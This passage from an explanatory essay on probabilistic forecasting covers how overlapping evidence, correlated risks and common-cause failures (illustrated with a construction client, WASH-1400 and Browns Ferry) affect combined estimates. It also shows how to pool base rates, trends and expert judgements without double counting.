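In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) applied this average and several simpler methods to risk factors for cardiovascular disease. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) instead divided the total according to a single sequence of effects. That makes more sense when one factor clearly leads to the next, as unprotected sex does to HIV infection.

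Shapley values are a fair way to divide credit or blame, but they can mislead someone deciding what to fix. A client who can speed up permits but can't do anything about storms would save 70 projects, not the 40 that the Shapley value assigns to permits.

The same averaging can divide a joint likelihood ratio between signs. Each of the contractor's signs adds 1.10 to the log-odds if it comes first and 0.33 if it comes second. The average is 0.71, or a likelihood ratio of 2.04, and squaring that gives the joint ratio of 4.2. An analyst who wants a checklist with one number per sign could use 2.04 for each when both signs are present, but a project with only one sign would need a different correction.

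### Why redundant evidence feels convincing

Overlapping risk factors tend to agree, and people find agreement reassuring. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked people to predict students' grades from each of two pairs of aptitude tests. They said that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. They swapped the test names between the pairs for half the participants, so the names could not explain the result. People were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair.

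People should be less confident when they predict grades from two highly correlated tests than from two uncorrelated ones. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades. By the formula that Hogarth used for panels of experts, two uncorrelated tests together have a correlation of 0.57 with grades. Two tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42, so the second adds almost nothing to the first. Kahneman and Tversky called unjustified confidence in a prediction the illusion of validity, and noted that it often persists even in people who know about it. Interviewers, for example, still feel sure about candidates after learning how poorly interviews predict performance.

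The experiment measured confidence, while the difference in accuracy follows from the mathematics. In a study of bank lending, loan officers chose five related financial ratios and used them to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Dawes picked that ratio after the outcomes were known, which gave it an advantage, but the officers still did no better with five ratios and professional experience.

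### Simple scores with equal weights

Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. He proposed putting all the factors on a common scale, setting their signs so that higher values always indicate the same outcome, and adding them up with equal weights. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts Dawes's example of predicting whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The formula was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and, in Dawes's account, all 12 unhappy ones.

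Dawes compared such scores with human judges and with regression. The numbers in this table are correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| What was predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
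| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Regression beat equal weights only for psychiatric diagnosis, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, or 78 patients per predictor. The two Illinois rows use the same 90 students, so they provide only one test of equal weights against regression, with nine students per predictor. Dawes cites simulations suggesting that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal weights on new cases. Forecasters of rare harms will usually have fewer cases per predictor than that.

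The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same factors produce similar scores, especially when the factors overlap. If two factors are uncorrelated, a score that gives the first double weight has a correlation of 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.93.

The choice of factors matters just as much when they are all weighted equally. If three of the five items on a checklist are signs of the same cash shortage, the shortage gets three fifths of the weight. The analyst should merge those three into one item before adding up the score.

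An equal-weight score also ranks cases without giving a probability. To get a probability, the analyst can look up how often past cases with the same score ended badly. For the contractor, the score is the number of signs present, and the frequencies are 4.4% for no signs, 12% for one and 32% for two. These frequencies already allow for the overlap because they are calculated from the outcomes. With ten signs, the analyst would need frequencies for 11 scores instead of 1,024 combinations.

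## Chains of steps and totals of overlapping risks

Warning signs are evidence about a single outcome, but forecasters also build probabilities out of several separate events. The client's office will open on time only if six steps, from the permits to the lifts, all go to plan. It will suffer serious damage if any one of six accidents happens, such as a fire or a burst water main. Forecasters call an outcome conjunctive if it needs every step, and disjunctive if any one event is enough. Estimates of AI catastrophe take both forms. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises, while readers of a Delphi survey covering 24 AI risks may be tempted to add the risks up.

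Positive dependence raises the chance that every step succeeds but lowers the chance of at least one accident. If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of success and they are independent, the office has a $0.7^6$, or 12%, chance of opening on time. If the steps all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 70%. With a 5% chance of each accident, the chance of at least one is 26% if they are independent, but only 5% if they always happen together.

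This is because a forecaster who adds the probabilities of two events has to subtract the overlap, as with the storms and flooding earlier. Positive correlation makes the events coincide more often, which raises the overlap (the probability of the chain) and so lowers the total.

### How far dependence can move the answer

The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are the lowest and highest possible answers when a forecaster knows the probability $p_i$ of each of $n$ events but nothing about how they are related:

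$$\max\left(0,\ \sum p_i-(n-1)\right) \le P(\text{all}) \le \min p_i$$

$$\max p_i \le P(\text{at least one}) \le \min\left(1,\ \sum p_i\right)$$

A chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. Its probability is lowest when the steps' failures overlap as little as possible. If six steps each fail 30% of the time, their failure rates add up to 180%, which is enough for at least one step to fail in every case, so the lower bound is zero.

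| Calculation | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of six steps at 70% | 0% | 12% | 70% |
| All of six steps at 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| At least one of six accidents at 5% | 5% | 26% | 30% |

Assuming independence is fairly cautious when estimating the probability that at least one of several small risks occurs, because the result is close to the maximum. For the probability that every step in a chain occurs, the assumption can be badly wrong, and the possible relative error grows as the steps become less probable. If three failures each have a probability of 1%, the probability of all three is one in a million if they are independent, but it could be as high as one in a hundred if they are not.

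The probability of a chain is lowest, and that of a total highest, when each event makes the others less likely. Most risks share causes and so tend to occur together. The true probability of a chain is therefore usually higher than it would be if the risks were independent, and that of a total is usually lower.

### Events that influence each other and estimates that share an error

In a lecture on nuclear safety, Zio (2025) divides dependent failures into common-cause failures, which result directly from a shared root cause, and cascading failures, in which one part breaks and puts more load on the rest. On the building site, a hard frost might be a common cause that stops both the concreting and the crane, and late steel might start a cascade by making the crane hire lapse.

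The total risk can also be larger when earlier events influence later ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing attackers who learn from their first 100 failed attempts before making the next. Treating the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed would understate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

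Estimates can be wrong together even when the events don't affect one another. Suppose all six of the 70% figures come from one consultant, who may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The true rate for every step is either 90% or 50%, and the client thinks these are equally likely. Each step still has a 70% chance, but the chain's chance of success is $0.9^6$ = 53% in one case and $0.5^6$ = 1.6% in the other. The average is 27%, more than twice the 12% found by treating the steps as independent and multiplying the six 70% figures.

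The increase occurs because the steps share a rate. If each step's rate were independently either 90% or 50%, the chain's probability would be back at 12%, however unsure the client was about each rate.

Shared error and physical dependence can give the same probability for one building but different forecasts for many. A developer with ten such offices, all assessed by this consultant, should expect an average of 2.7 to open on time, but the actual number will probably be about five or none. If the dependence instead came from frosts and late steel that affected each site separately, the number would usually be closer to three. Better information about the consultant would also move the 27% towards 53% or 1.6%, but it would not stop one frost from delaying two steps.

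### How nuclear safety learned about common causes

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when they tried to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors, estimated how often a reactor core would melt. The study is usually called WASH-1400, after its report number. According to an NRC history, Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the three-year, $3 million project.

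WASH-1400 used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate in the tree is a chain, where every failure must happen, and an "or" gate is a total, where any one failure is enough. Engineers can measure how often valves and pumps fail, but core melts are too rare for that. If an accident needs three independent failures, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the accident.

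On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a worker's error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent backups for one another. The builders had broken rules on keeping cables apart, which were meant to prevent a fire in one cable tray from disabling a system and its backups together. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves failed early and the other four after five and a half hours. That left the reactor dependent on a pump meant for another purpose and too small to cope for long. Staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

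An appendix to WASH-1400 calculated a 63% chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner than they did. The formula treated their failure as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, but the valves failed because they all ran out of air from the same tank. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) note in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the same formula would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

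The NRC commissioned their review after critics attacked WASH-1400. The review's harshest passage concerns the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The lower estimate assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives $10^{-12}$. The upper estimate assumed that when one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all three do, which gives $10^{-6}$. WASH-1400 then took the geometric mean of the two, $10^{-9}$.

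Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The arithmetic mean of the same two numbers is about 500 times WASH-1400's answer, and it is the right average if one of the two models is correct and each is equally likely to be. Even a 1% chance that the upper model is correct would give $10^{-8}$, ten times WASH-1400's answer.

There was some evidence that WASH-1400 had been too optimistic about shutdown. Engineers in Germany had found the shutdown system of a US-designed reactor inoperable during a test. Lewis and colleagues used that one failure in 659 reactor-years to put the chance that the system fails when needed at about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate, though a single event can't support a precise rate.

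They also doubted that the study had looked at the right accidents. WASH-1400 followed only sequences that seemed reasonably probable on normal analysis, but a fire or an earthquake can set off sequences that this criterion excludes. They advised concentrating on guarding against the initiating events, most of which are known.

The reviewers praised the fault-tree method and did not conclude that reactors were more dangerous than WASH-1400 claimed. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. Some of its errors made reactors look too dangerous. For instance, staff had improvised well at Browns Ferry, and the study gave little credit for that. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the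 review with two by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that WASH-1400's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Both could be right, since an estimate can be too high and its error bars too narrow.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, one of several that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, cover, is the simplest way to include a common cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails with probability $Q$, and a share $\beta$ of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The system fails if the common cause occurs or if both pumps fail separately:

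$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2$$

With $Q$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Under independence it would be 0.01%.

| Pumps, all of which must fail | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Even if a common cause accounts for just 1% of each pump's failures, it doubles the chance that both pumps fail. A third pump would cut the risk of total failure by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but when the common cause accounts for 10% of failures, it cuts the risk by only 7%, because the common cause disables the third pump too. If the plant needed both pumps to work, the same 10% share would reduce the risk that at least one fails from 1.99% to 1.89%.

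Engineers can estimate the share from records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the alpha factor, the share of failure events that disable a given number of parts at once. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, it estimates that 1.07% of events disable both pumps in a pair. Each such event counts as two pump failures, so $\beta$ is about 2.1%. The alpha factor rises to 3.47% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures. Knowing why one pump failed should therefore change a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the other fails too.

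These estimates are getting harder to make. The NRC's database recorded about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 (164 in total), but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020 (13 in total). Ma and colleagues think estimation may need a new method. Forecasters of newer risks usually have no such records, so they depend on experts.

### Asking for each step given the earlier ones

The method that needs the least data avoids correlations altogether. The probability of a chain is always

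$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)\times \cdots$$

where the bar means "given". The forecaster asks an expert for the probability of the first step, then for the second on the assumption that the first has happened, and so on. Six steps need six numbers. If the consultant's figures share an error, as in the earlier example, the correct answers are 70%, 76%, 81%, 84%, 87% and 88%, and their product is 27%. They rise because each success makes it more probable that the true rate is 90%.

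Experts have to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded and work out what else would probably be true. An expert who accepts this assumption but still answers 70% for every step has given unconditional probabilities, and a six-step chain comes out at 12%. Before asking experts for a number, it helps to ask them why the earlier steps might have succeeded.

The forecaster can check an expert's answers by asking about the steps in reverse order. Suppose the expert gives a 70% chance that the permits arrive and a 76% chance that the groundworks go well if the permits arrive, so the chance of both is 53%. If the same expert gives a 70% chance that the groundworks go well and a 90% chance that the permits arrive if the groundworks go well, the chance of both is 63%. The two results should be equal, so at least one answer must be wrong.

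For a total, the forecaster instead asks for the chance of each accident given that none of the earlier ones has happened, multiplies the chances of escape, and subtracts the result from one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a stormy year, in which each of six accidents has a 41% chance, and that in any other year each has a 1% chance. Each accident still has a 5% chance on average, but the conditional chance falls from 5% for the first accident to 1.3% for the sixth. The total is 15%, compared with 26% if the accidents were independent.

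### Common parents in a Bayesian network

The client may also want to know the chance that exactly two steps fail, or how the forecast should change if the third step fails and the fifth succeeds. Answering every such question for six steps takes 63 probabilities. A Bayesian network with a common parent, like the cash shortage behind the contractor's warning signs, can reduce this to 13. One is the probability of the parent, and each step has two more, one for when the parent is present and one for when it is absent. The research organisation SaferAI uses Bayesian networks to model AI-assisted cyberattacks.

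The parent can be a physical cause, such as a hard winter, or an unknown that affects all the estimates, such as the consultant's bias. The beta-factor model is a small network of this kind in which the parent disables every pump.

Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks because they make a model's assumptions visible and can combine expert knowledge with data. They also warn that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to validate. The chain's probability also depends on how strong the parent's effect is. If the two possible rates in the consultant example were 80% and 60% instead of 90% and 50%, the chain would have a probability of 15%. If they were 100% and 40%, it would be 50%. Experts have to estimate the rate under each condition, although they may only have seen the conditions mixed together.

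### Copulas and joint extremes

Many risks are quantities, such as weeks of delay or money lost, and splitting them into yes-or-no events throws information away. A copula is a function that ties separate distributions together with a chosen dependence and leaves each one unchanged. If $F$ gives the probability that the delay is at most $x$, and $G$ the probability that the overrun in cost is at most $y$, then

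$$P(\text{delay} \le x,\ \text{overrun} \le y) = C\left(F(x), G(y)\right)$$

where $C$ is the copula. The forecaster can take $F$ from past projects and $G$ from an expert, and choose $C$ separately.

The Gaussian copula is a common choice. A computer draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation and converts each to a percentile. It then looks up the delay and the overrun at those percentiles, and repeats this thousands of times. Experts have to supply one correlation for each pair of quantities, so six quantities require 15 correlations.

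The Gaussian copula represents joint extremes badly because, unless the correlation is exactly 1, the two quantities become almost independent far enough into the tails. A Student t copula divides both normal numbers by the same random factor, which occasionally makes both extreme at once. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas and four degrees of freedom for the t copula (fewer would make joint extremes more common).

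| Given that the delay is above this percentile | Chance that the overrun is too, if independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

At the 99.9th percentile, the choice of copula changes the answer by a factor of about five, even when the correlation is the same. A sample of 100 past projects would contain about one delay above the 99th percentile, so the forecaster could hardly tell from it which copula was right. Copulas therefore need the most data of the three methods. Without such data, the forecaster can ask experts about the tail directly: if the delay is the worst in a hundred projects, how likely is the overrun to be the worst in a hundred too?

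### Reporting the effect of an assumed correlation

With any method, forecasters often guess the strength of the dependence, so readers need to see how much the answer relies on that guess. In the next table, the six steps share one unknown probability, described by a beta distribution with a mean of 70%, and the six accidents share another with a mean of 5%.

| Correlation between any two events | All six steps happen | At least one accident happens |
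|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which would look weak in most data, more than doubles the probability of the chain. The forecaster should also report the correlation at which a decision would change. If the client will sign a lease for the opening date only when the chance of meeting it is at least 25%, the decision depends on whether the correlation is above about 0.2, so the experts can concentrate on that question.

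Another way to report sensitivity is to remove the dependence and recalculate the risk. The NRC set the common-cause terms to zero in five plant risk studies to summarise how much common causes contributed. For the two pumps with a 10% common-cause share, this lowers the chance of joint failure from 0.108% to 0.008%, so the common cause accounts for over 90% of that risk.

When the data are too thin for a single number, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give only bounds, if they are narrow enough to be useful. Fréchet bounds of 0% and 70% are too wide. The client could narrow them by ruling out negative correlation, which raises the lower bound to 12%, and by asking the experts for the strongest common cause they consider plausible. If that cause is the consultant's error, with rates of 90% and 50%, the range is 12% to 27%.

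## Putting the three sources together

The client buys steel from a small supplier and wants to know whether it will fail within a year. Each year 8% of similar suppliers fail. This supplier's delivery times have lengthened for four quarters in a row. That trend is seen at 40% of suppliers that fail in the following year and 20% of those that survive, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. A panel of three steel traders puts the chance of failure at 25%. (All these figures are invented.) The right way to combine the three sources depends mainly on what the traders had already taken into account in their estimate.

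### Four designs

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate updated by the trend and the experts | A prior probability and a likelihood ratio for each other source | A probability, possibly outside the range of the separate forecasts | The sources share evidence, or the likelihood ratios are guesses |
| Weighted average | A complete forecast from each source, and weights | A probability inside that range | Each source knows something the others don't |
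| Joint statistical model | Past forecasts from every source, with outcomes | A full distribution that allows for shared errors | Past forecasts are few, or the sources have changed |
| Experts judge last | The statistics and the experts' own knowledge | The experts' final probability | Nobody can tell how much weight each item got |

The first design starts from odds of 8/92, or 0.087, and doubles them for the trend, which gives a probability of 15%. The traders' forecast is harder to include because they gave a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. To get a ratio, the analyst has to divide the traders' odds by the odds they started from, then remove the effect of any evidence they share with the trend.

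*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) describes a looser version of this design. The forecaster combines several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusts the result with inside knowledge. In his example, a diner chooses a restaurant using online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, then adjusts the choice after eating a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. The adjustment is safe because none of the earlier sources could have accounted for the fruit. Adjusting for another friend's complaint about the restaurant could count the same problem twice, because the online reviews might already reflect it.

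A weighted average needs a complete forecast from each source. The base rate gives 8%, the trend applied to the base rate gives 15%, and the traders give 25%, for a plain average of 16%. Because all three forecasts include the base rate but only the traders' forecast includes their private knowledge, an equally weighted average on the log-odds scale keeps all of the base rate and only a third of that knowledge.

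This is one reason why averages tend to be under-confident, as in Ranjan and Gneiting's proof. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that the problem can also come from giving private information too little weight, and not only, as some writers say, from counting shared information too often. Averaging limits the damage from a bad source. If the traders had carelessly said 90%, the average would be 38%, while the first design would give at least 90%.

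Averages can also allow for shared errors, as Bates and Granger's weights do. A joint statistical model uses past forecasts to estimate how large each source's errors tend to be and how closely they are correlated with the other sources' errors. Winkler (1981) developed such a model for experts, models and other sources in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, and found the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

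Suppose the trend and the traders both predict that the steel will arrive six weeks late. Each forecast has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four weeks, and the client will lose a tenant if the steel is more than twelve weeks late. The chance of losing the tenant is 1.7% if the two errors are uncorrelated, 4.2% if their correlation is 0.5, and 6.2% if it is 0.9. Past records may not be enough to determine the correlation. If 20 earlier pairs of forecasts showed a correlation of 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, and the chance of losing the tenant would range from 2.0% to 5.5%.

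Bayesian predictive synthesis is a more general joint model. The forecaster treats the whole probability distribution from each source as data. A complete Bayesian model would then need the probability of receiving any given set of distributions under every possible outcome, which, according to *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (2016), "is not easily conceptualized". The method uses a simpler formula instead:

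$$p(y \mid \text{sources}) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_J)\, h_1(x_1)\cdots h_J(x_J)\, dx_1\cdots dx_J$$

Here $h_j$ is the distribution from source $j$, and $y$ is the outcome. The synthesis function $\alpha$ is the forecaster's rule for predicting $y$ given one value from each source, $x_1$ to $x_J$. In practice, a computer draws one value from each distribution, applies the rule, and repeats this thousands of times. If the rule is a regression fitted to past forecasts, it can correct for a source that is always too low and allow for two sources whose errors are correlated.

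Forecasters have applied the method to GDP, inflation and oil prices, according to *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024), which also supplies two proofs missing from the earlier literature. The sources can include human experts, but *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) notes that most applications combine only statistical models. Forecasters therefore have less experience with the client's mix of expert judgement and statistics. A one-off question also has no past forecasts to which the method can be fitted.

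In the last design, the client shows the traders the 8% and the delivery figures and asks for a final probability. The traders can see where the statistics repeat what they already knew and can use facts that no model includes.

But they may still neglect the base rate, like the expert on the Israeli curriculum team. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that an adjusted estimate usually stays too close to its starting number. A trader who sees the 8% first may therefore give a lower final answer than one who forms a view before seeing it.

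Experts sometimes extend a trend in their numerical forecasts while explaining in the text why it will end. Computer processor speeds rose for decades and then stalled in about 2004. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a researcher who had studied the semiconductor industry's forecasting reports for him says that the reports identified the main obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. Yet the speeds projected in the 2001 to 2005 editions were far too high, and the projections became pessimistic only in 2007. The reports called these figures targets, which may excuse the error. Still, a forecaster who treated them as independent expert support for the trend would have counted the trend twice and missed what the experts knew about its limits.

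### When to average and when to multiply

A mixture is appropriate when one of several methods is right and nobody knows which. Suppose the supplier has a 5% chance of failing if its bank renews a loan and a 45% chance if the bank refuses, and the two decisions are equally likely. The overall chance of failure is the average, 25%. Multiplying the two odds would give 4%, which is below both forecasts and is wrong because the loan can't be both renewed and refused.

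Multiplying odds is appropriate when each source adds information. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a reader who gives a claim a probability of 40% and then reads a columnist who gives it 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 2/3 × 4 = 2.67, or a probability of 73%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplication has the advantage that the order in which the reader learns things doesn't matter.

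The difference shows when a second columnist gives the claim 20%. If the reader averages after each column, the final answer is 40% when the columnist who said 80% comes first and 55% when that columnist comes second. Multiplying the odds gives 40% in either order, but it treats each columnist's odds as a likelihood ratio, as though the columnist had started from 50%. If the first columnist had started from the reader's own 40% and the reader knew nothing else, the reader should adopt the 80%.

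In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and the geometric mean of odds for experts' overall views. Commenters point out that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that an expert's overall view is also a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively replies that the choice depends on how far the forecasters have used different information.

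One commenter estimated extinction risk by fitting several probability distributions to the same data, and the answers differed by many orders of magnitude. If three distributions gave estimates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 3%, for example, the mean would be about 1% and the median 0.01%. The commenter preferred the median. Sevilla would report both but preferred the mean, because it shows that almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the third distribution is right, so ruling that out should come first. The mean seems the better guide if each distribution has a one-in-three chance of being right, but a distribution that fits the data badly should get less weight.

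Evidence can change the weights in a mixture. If new data are twice as probable under one of two equally weighted methods as under the other, its weight rises from 50% to 67%. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to one method, even if every method is partly wrong and a combination would predict better. According to another comment on Muehlhauser's post, Monteith and colleagues changed the standard procedure to weigh combinations of models instead of single models, which did better in their tests. A base rate, a trend and a panel are usually each partly informative, so putting nearly all the weight on one loses information from the others.

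An analyst can use both operations in one calculation. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) treats weighted averages of distributions as a special case of predictive synthesis, a method that covers both choosing between sources and correcting their biases. In a simpler forecast like the client's, the analyst can multiply the evidence under each assumption about the overlap and then average the results.

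### Correcting an intuitive estimate

All this assumes that the traders' 25% needs no correction. Kahneman and Tversky thought that intuitive predictions are usually too extreme because people match the prediction to their impression of the case. For example, an editor who ranks a manuscript in the top 5% of those he has read predicts that its sales will also be in the top 5%. That prediction would be justified only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly.

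Their remedy has five steps. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, and judges how well such estimates predict outcomes. The analyst then moves the estimate toward the class average:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{class average} + \rho\,(\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. At 1 the intuitive estimate stands, and at 0 the class average replaces it.

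Suppose the editor predicts sales of 12,000 copies, while books of this type sell 4,000 on average. He has no record of his past predictions, but thinks he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this percentage to a weight with the formula 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If he could order only 60% of pairs correctly, the estimate would be 5,600 copies.

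Kahneman and Tversky called this conversion crude, and it probably corrects too much. If predictions and sales were jointly normal, ordering 80% of pairs correctly would imply a correlation of 0.81 and a corrected estimate of about 10,500 copies. But people may overestimate how predictable outcomes are, because they remember when a strong first impression proved right.

The same correlation determines how wide the forecast's range should be. Under standard assumptions, the range for one book is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as wide as the range for its class. A correlation of 0.6 makes it 80% as wide, and 0.4 makes it 92% as wide. Intuitive ranges are usually much too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time.

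An expert may object that the first estimate already allowed for uncertainty. Kahneman and Tversky suggest checking this by asking what share of manuscripts made a stronger impression and what share of books sold more than 12,000 copies. If both answers are about 5%, the editor has matched his prediction to his impression. If the first is about 5% but the second is 15%, he has already moved his prediction part of the way to the average, and applying the full correction would count the class average twice.

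Another objection is that corrected forecasts almost never predict a bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that an editor who wants to identify a few exceptional books in advance will also label many ordinary ones exceptional. They admit that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. A later version in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1982) explains that they wanted to correct intuition instead of discarding it because knowledgeable people's predictions contain a lot of useful information.

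### The forecast worked in full

We assume for now that the traders' probability needs no such correction and that they started from the 8% base rate. Their odds are 25/75, or 0.333. Because these odds already include the base rate, the analyst multiplies them only by the part of the trend that the traders did not use.

| What the traders had used | Calculation | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
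| The base rate and all of the trend | 0.333 × 1 | 0.333 | 25% |
| The base rate and half of the trend | 0.333 × √2 | 0.471 | 32% |
| The base rate and none of the trend | 0.333 × 2 | 0.667 | 40% |

Half of the trend means half of its effect on the log-odds scale. The whole trend adds 0.69, so half adds 0.35, which is a likelihood ratio of √2, or 1.41. A panel's estimate could include half the trend because each trader gave the delivery figures half the weight they deserved. It could also do so because half the traders used the figures fully and the rest had never seen them, provided the analyst pooled their answers with the geometric mean of odds.

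Starting from the base rate gives the same results. The traders raised the odds from 0.087 to 0.333, a factor of 3.83. If they used all of the trend, a factor of 2 came from the trend and 1.92 from their own knowledge, so the combined odds are 0.087 × 2 × 1.92 = 0.333. If they used half of the trend, a factor of 1.41, their own knowledge contributed 3.83/1.41 = 2.71, and the combined odds are 0.087 × 2 × 2.71 = 0.471. If they used none of it, the full 3.83 came from their own knowledge, and the combined odds are 0.087 × 2 × 3.83 = 0.667.

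An analyst who multiplied all three numbers would get odds of 0.087 × 2 × 0.333 = 0.058, or a probability of 5.5%. That is below the base rate, although both the trend and the traders suggest that this supplier is riskier than most. The analyst has counted the low base rate twice, as in the example of the two tests for a genetic trait.

The 40% estimate also holds only if the traders' own knowledge is conditionally independent of the trend. Traders who have never seen the delivery figures may still know that the supplier can't pay its hauliers. If a cash shortage caused both problems, as with the contractor's two warning signs, the analyst needs a joint likelihood ratio.

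The traders' probability may also need correcting for overreaction. If past forecasts suggest that they move too far from the base rate, the analyst can keep, say, 60% of the distance on the log-odds scale, which reduces their 25% to 16%. If they had already used all of the trend, the forecast stays at 16%. If they had used none of it, the analyst then doubles the odds, which gives 28%. The corrections for unused evidence and overreaction can thus move the forecast in opposite directions, and making only one of them may make it worse.

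### A procedure for tracking the overlap

An analyst can learn a lot about the overlap before calculating anything by listing every item of evidence and checking which sources include it. For the supplier, the list might look like this:

| Item of evidence | Sources that include it | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of similar suppliers | Base rate; traders A, B and C | Many |
| Longer delivery times | Trend; trader A | Cash shortage |
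| Unpaid haulage bills | Trader B | Cash shortage |
| Loss of a large customer | Traders A, B and C | Falling demand |
| Finance director's resignation | Trader C | Unknown |

The combined estimate depends on how many of the three traders have already used the trend. If only one has, two thirds of the trend is new, and the combined odds are $0.333 \times 2^{2/3} = 0.529$, or a probability of 35%. The last column suggests that trader B may have used it too, because B's unpaid bills probably come from the same cash shortage as the slow deliveries. An analyst who groups items by common cause might therefore count two traders, which leaves one third of the trend as new and lowers the estimate to 30%. The table also shows that all three traders know about the lost customer, so their agreement about it is not three separate warnings.

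The analyst should ask the traders for their probabilities before showing them any statistics, again after showing them the base rate, and a third time after showing them the trend. Each change indicates how much of that information was new to them. If the traders say 25% before seeing the delivery figures and 40% afterwards, their odds have doubled and the trend was entirely new to them. A move to 32% suggests that half of it was new.

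If the traders don't change their answer, the reason is harder to interpret. They may have already known about the deliveries, or they may be clinging to their first answer. Asking what they knew helps to show which is true. Similarly, Clemen and colleagues found that direct questions were the most accurate way to elicit correlations.

The traders give their third answer after seeing everything, so it is already a complete forecast, and multiplying it by the trend would count the trend twice. Comparing it with the answer calculated from the earlier rounds is still useful. If the calculation gives 35% and the traders say 26%, either they have underreacted or they know of an overlap missing from the table.

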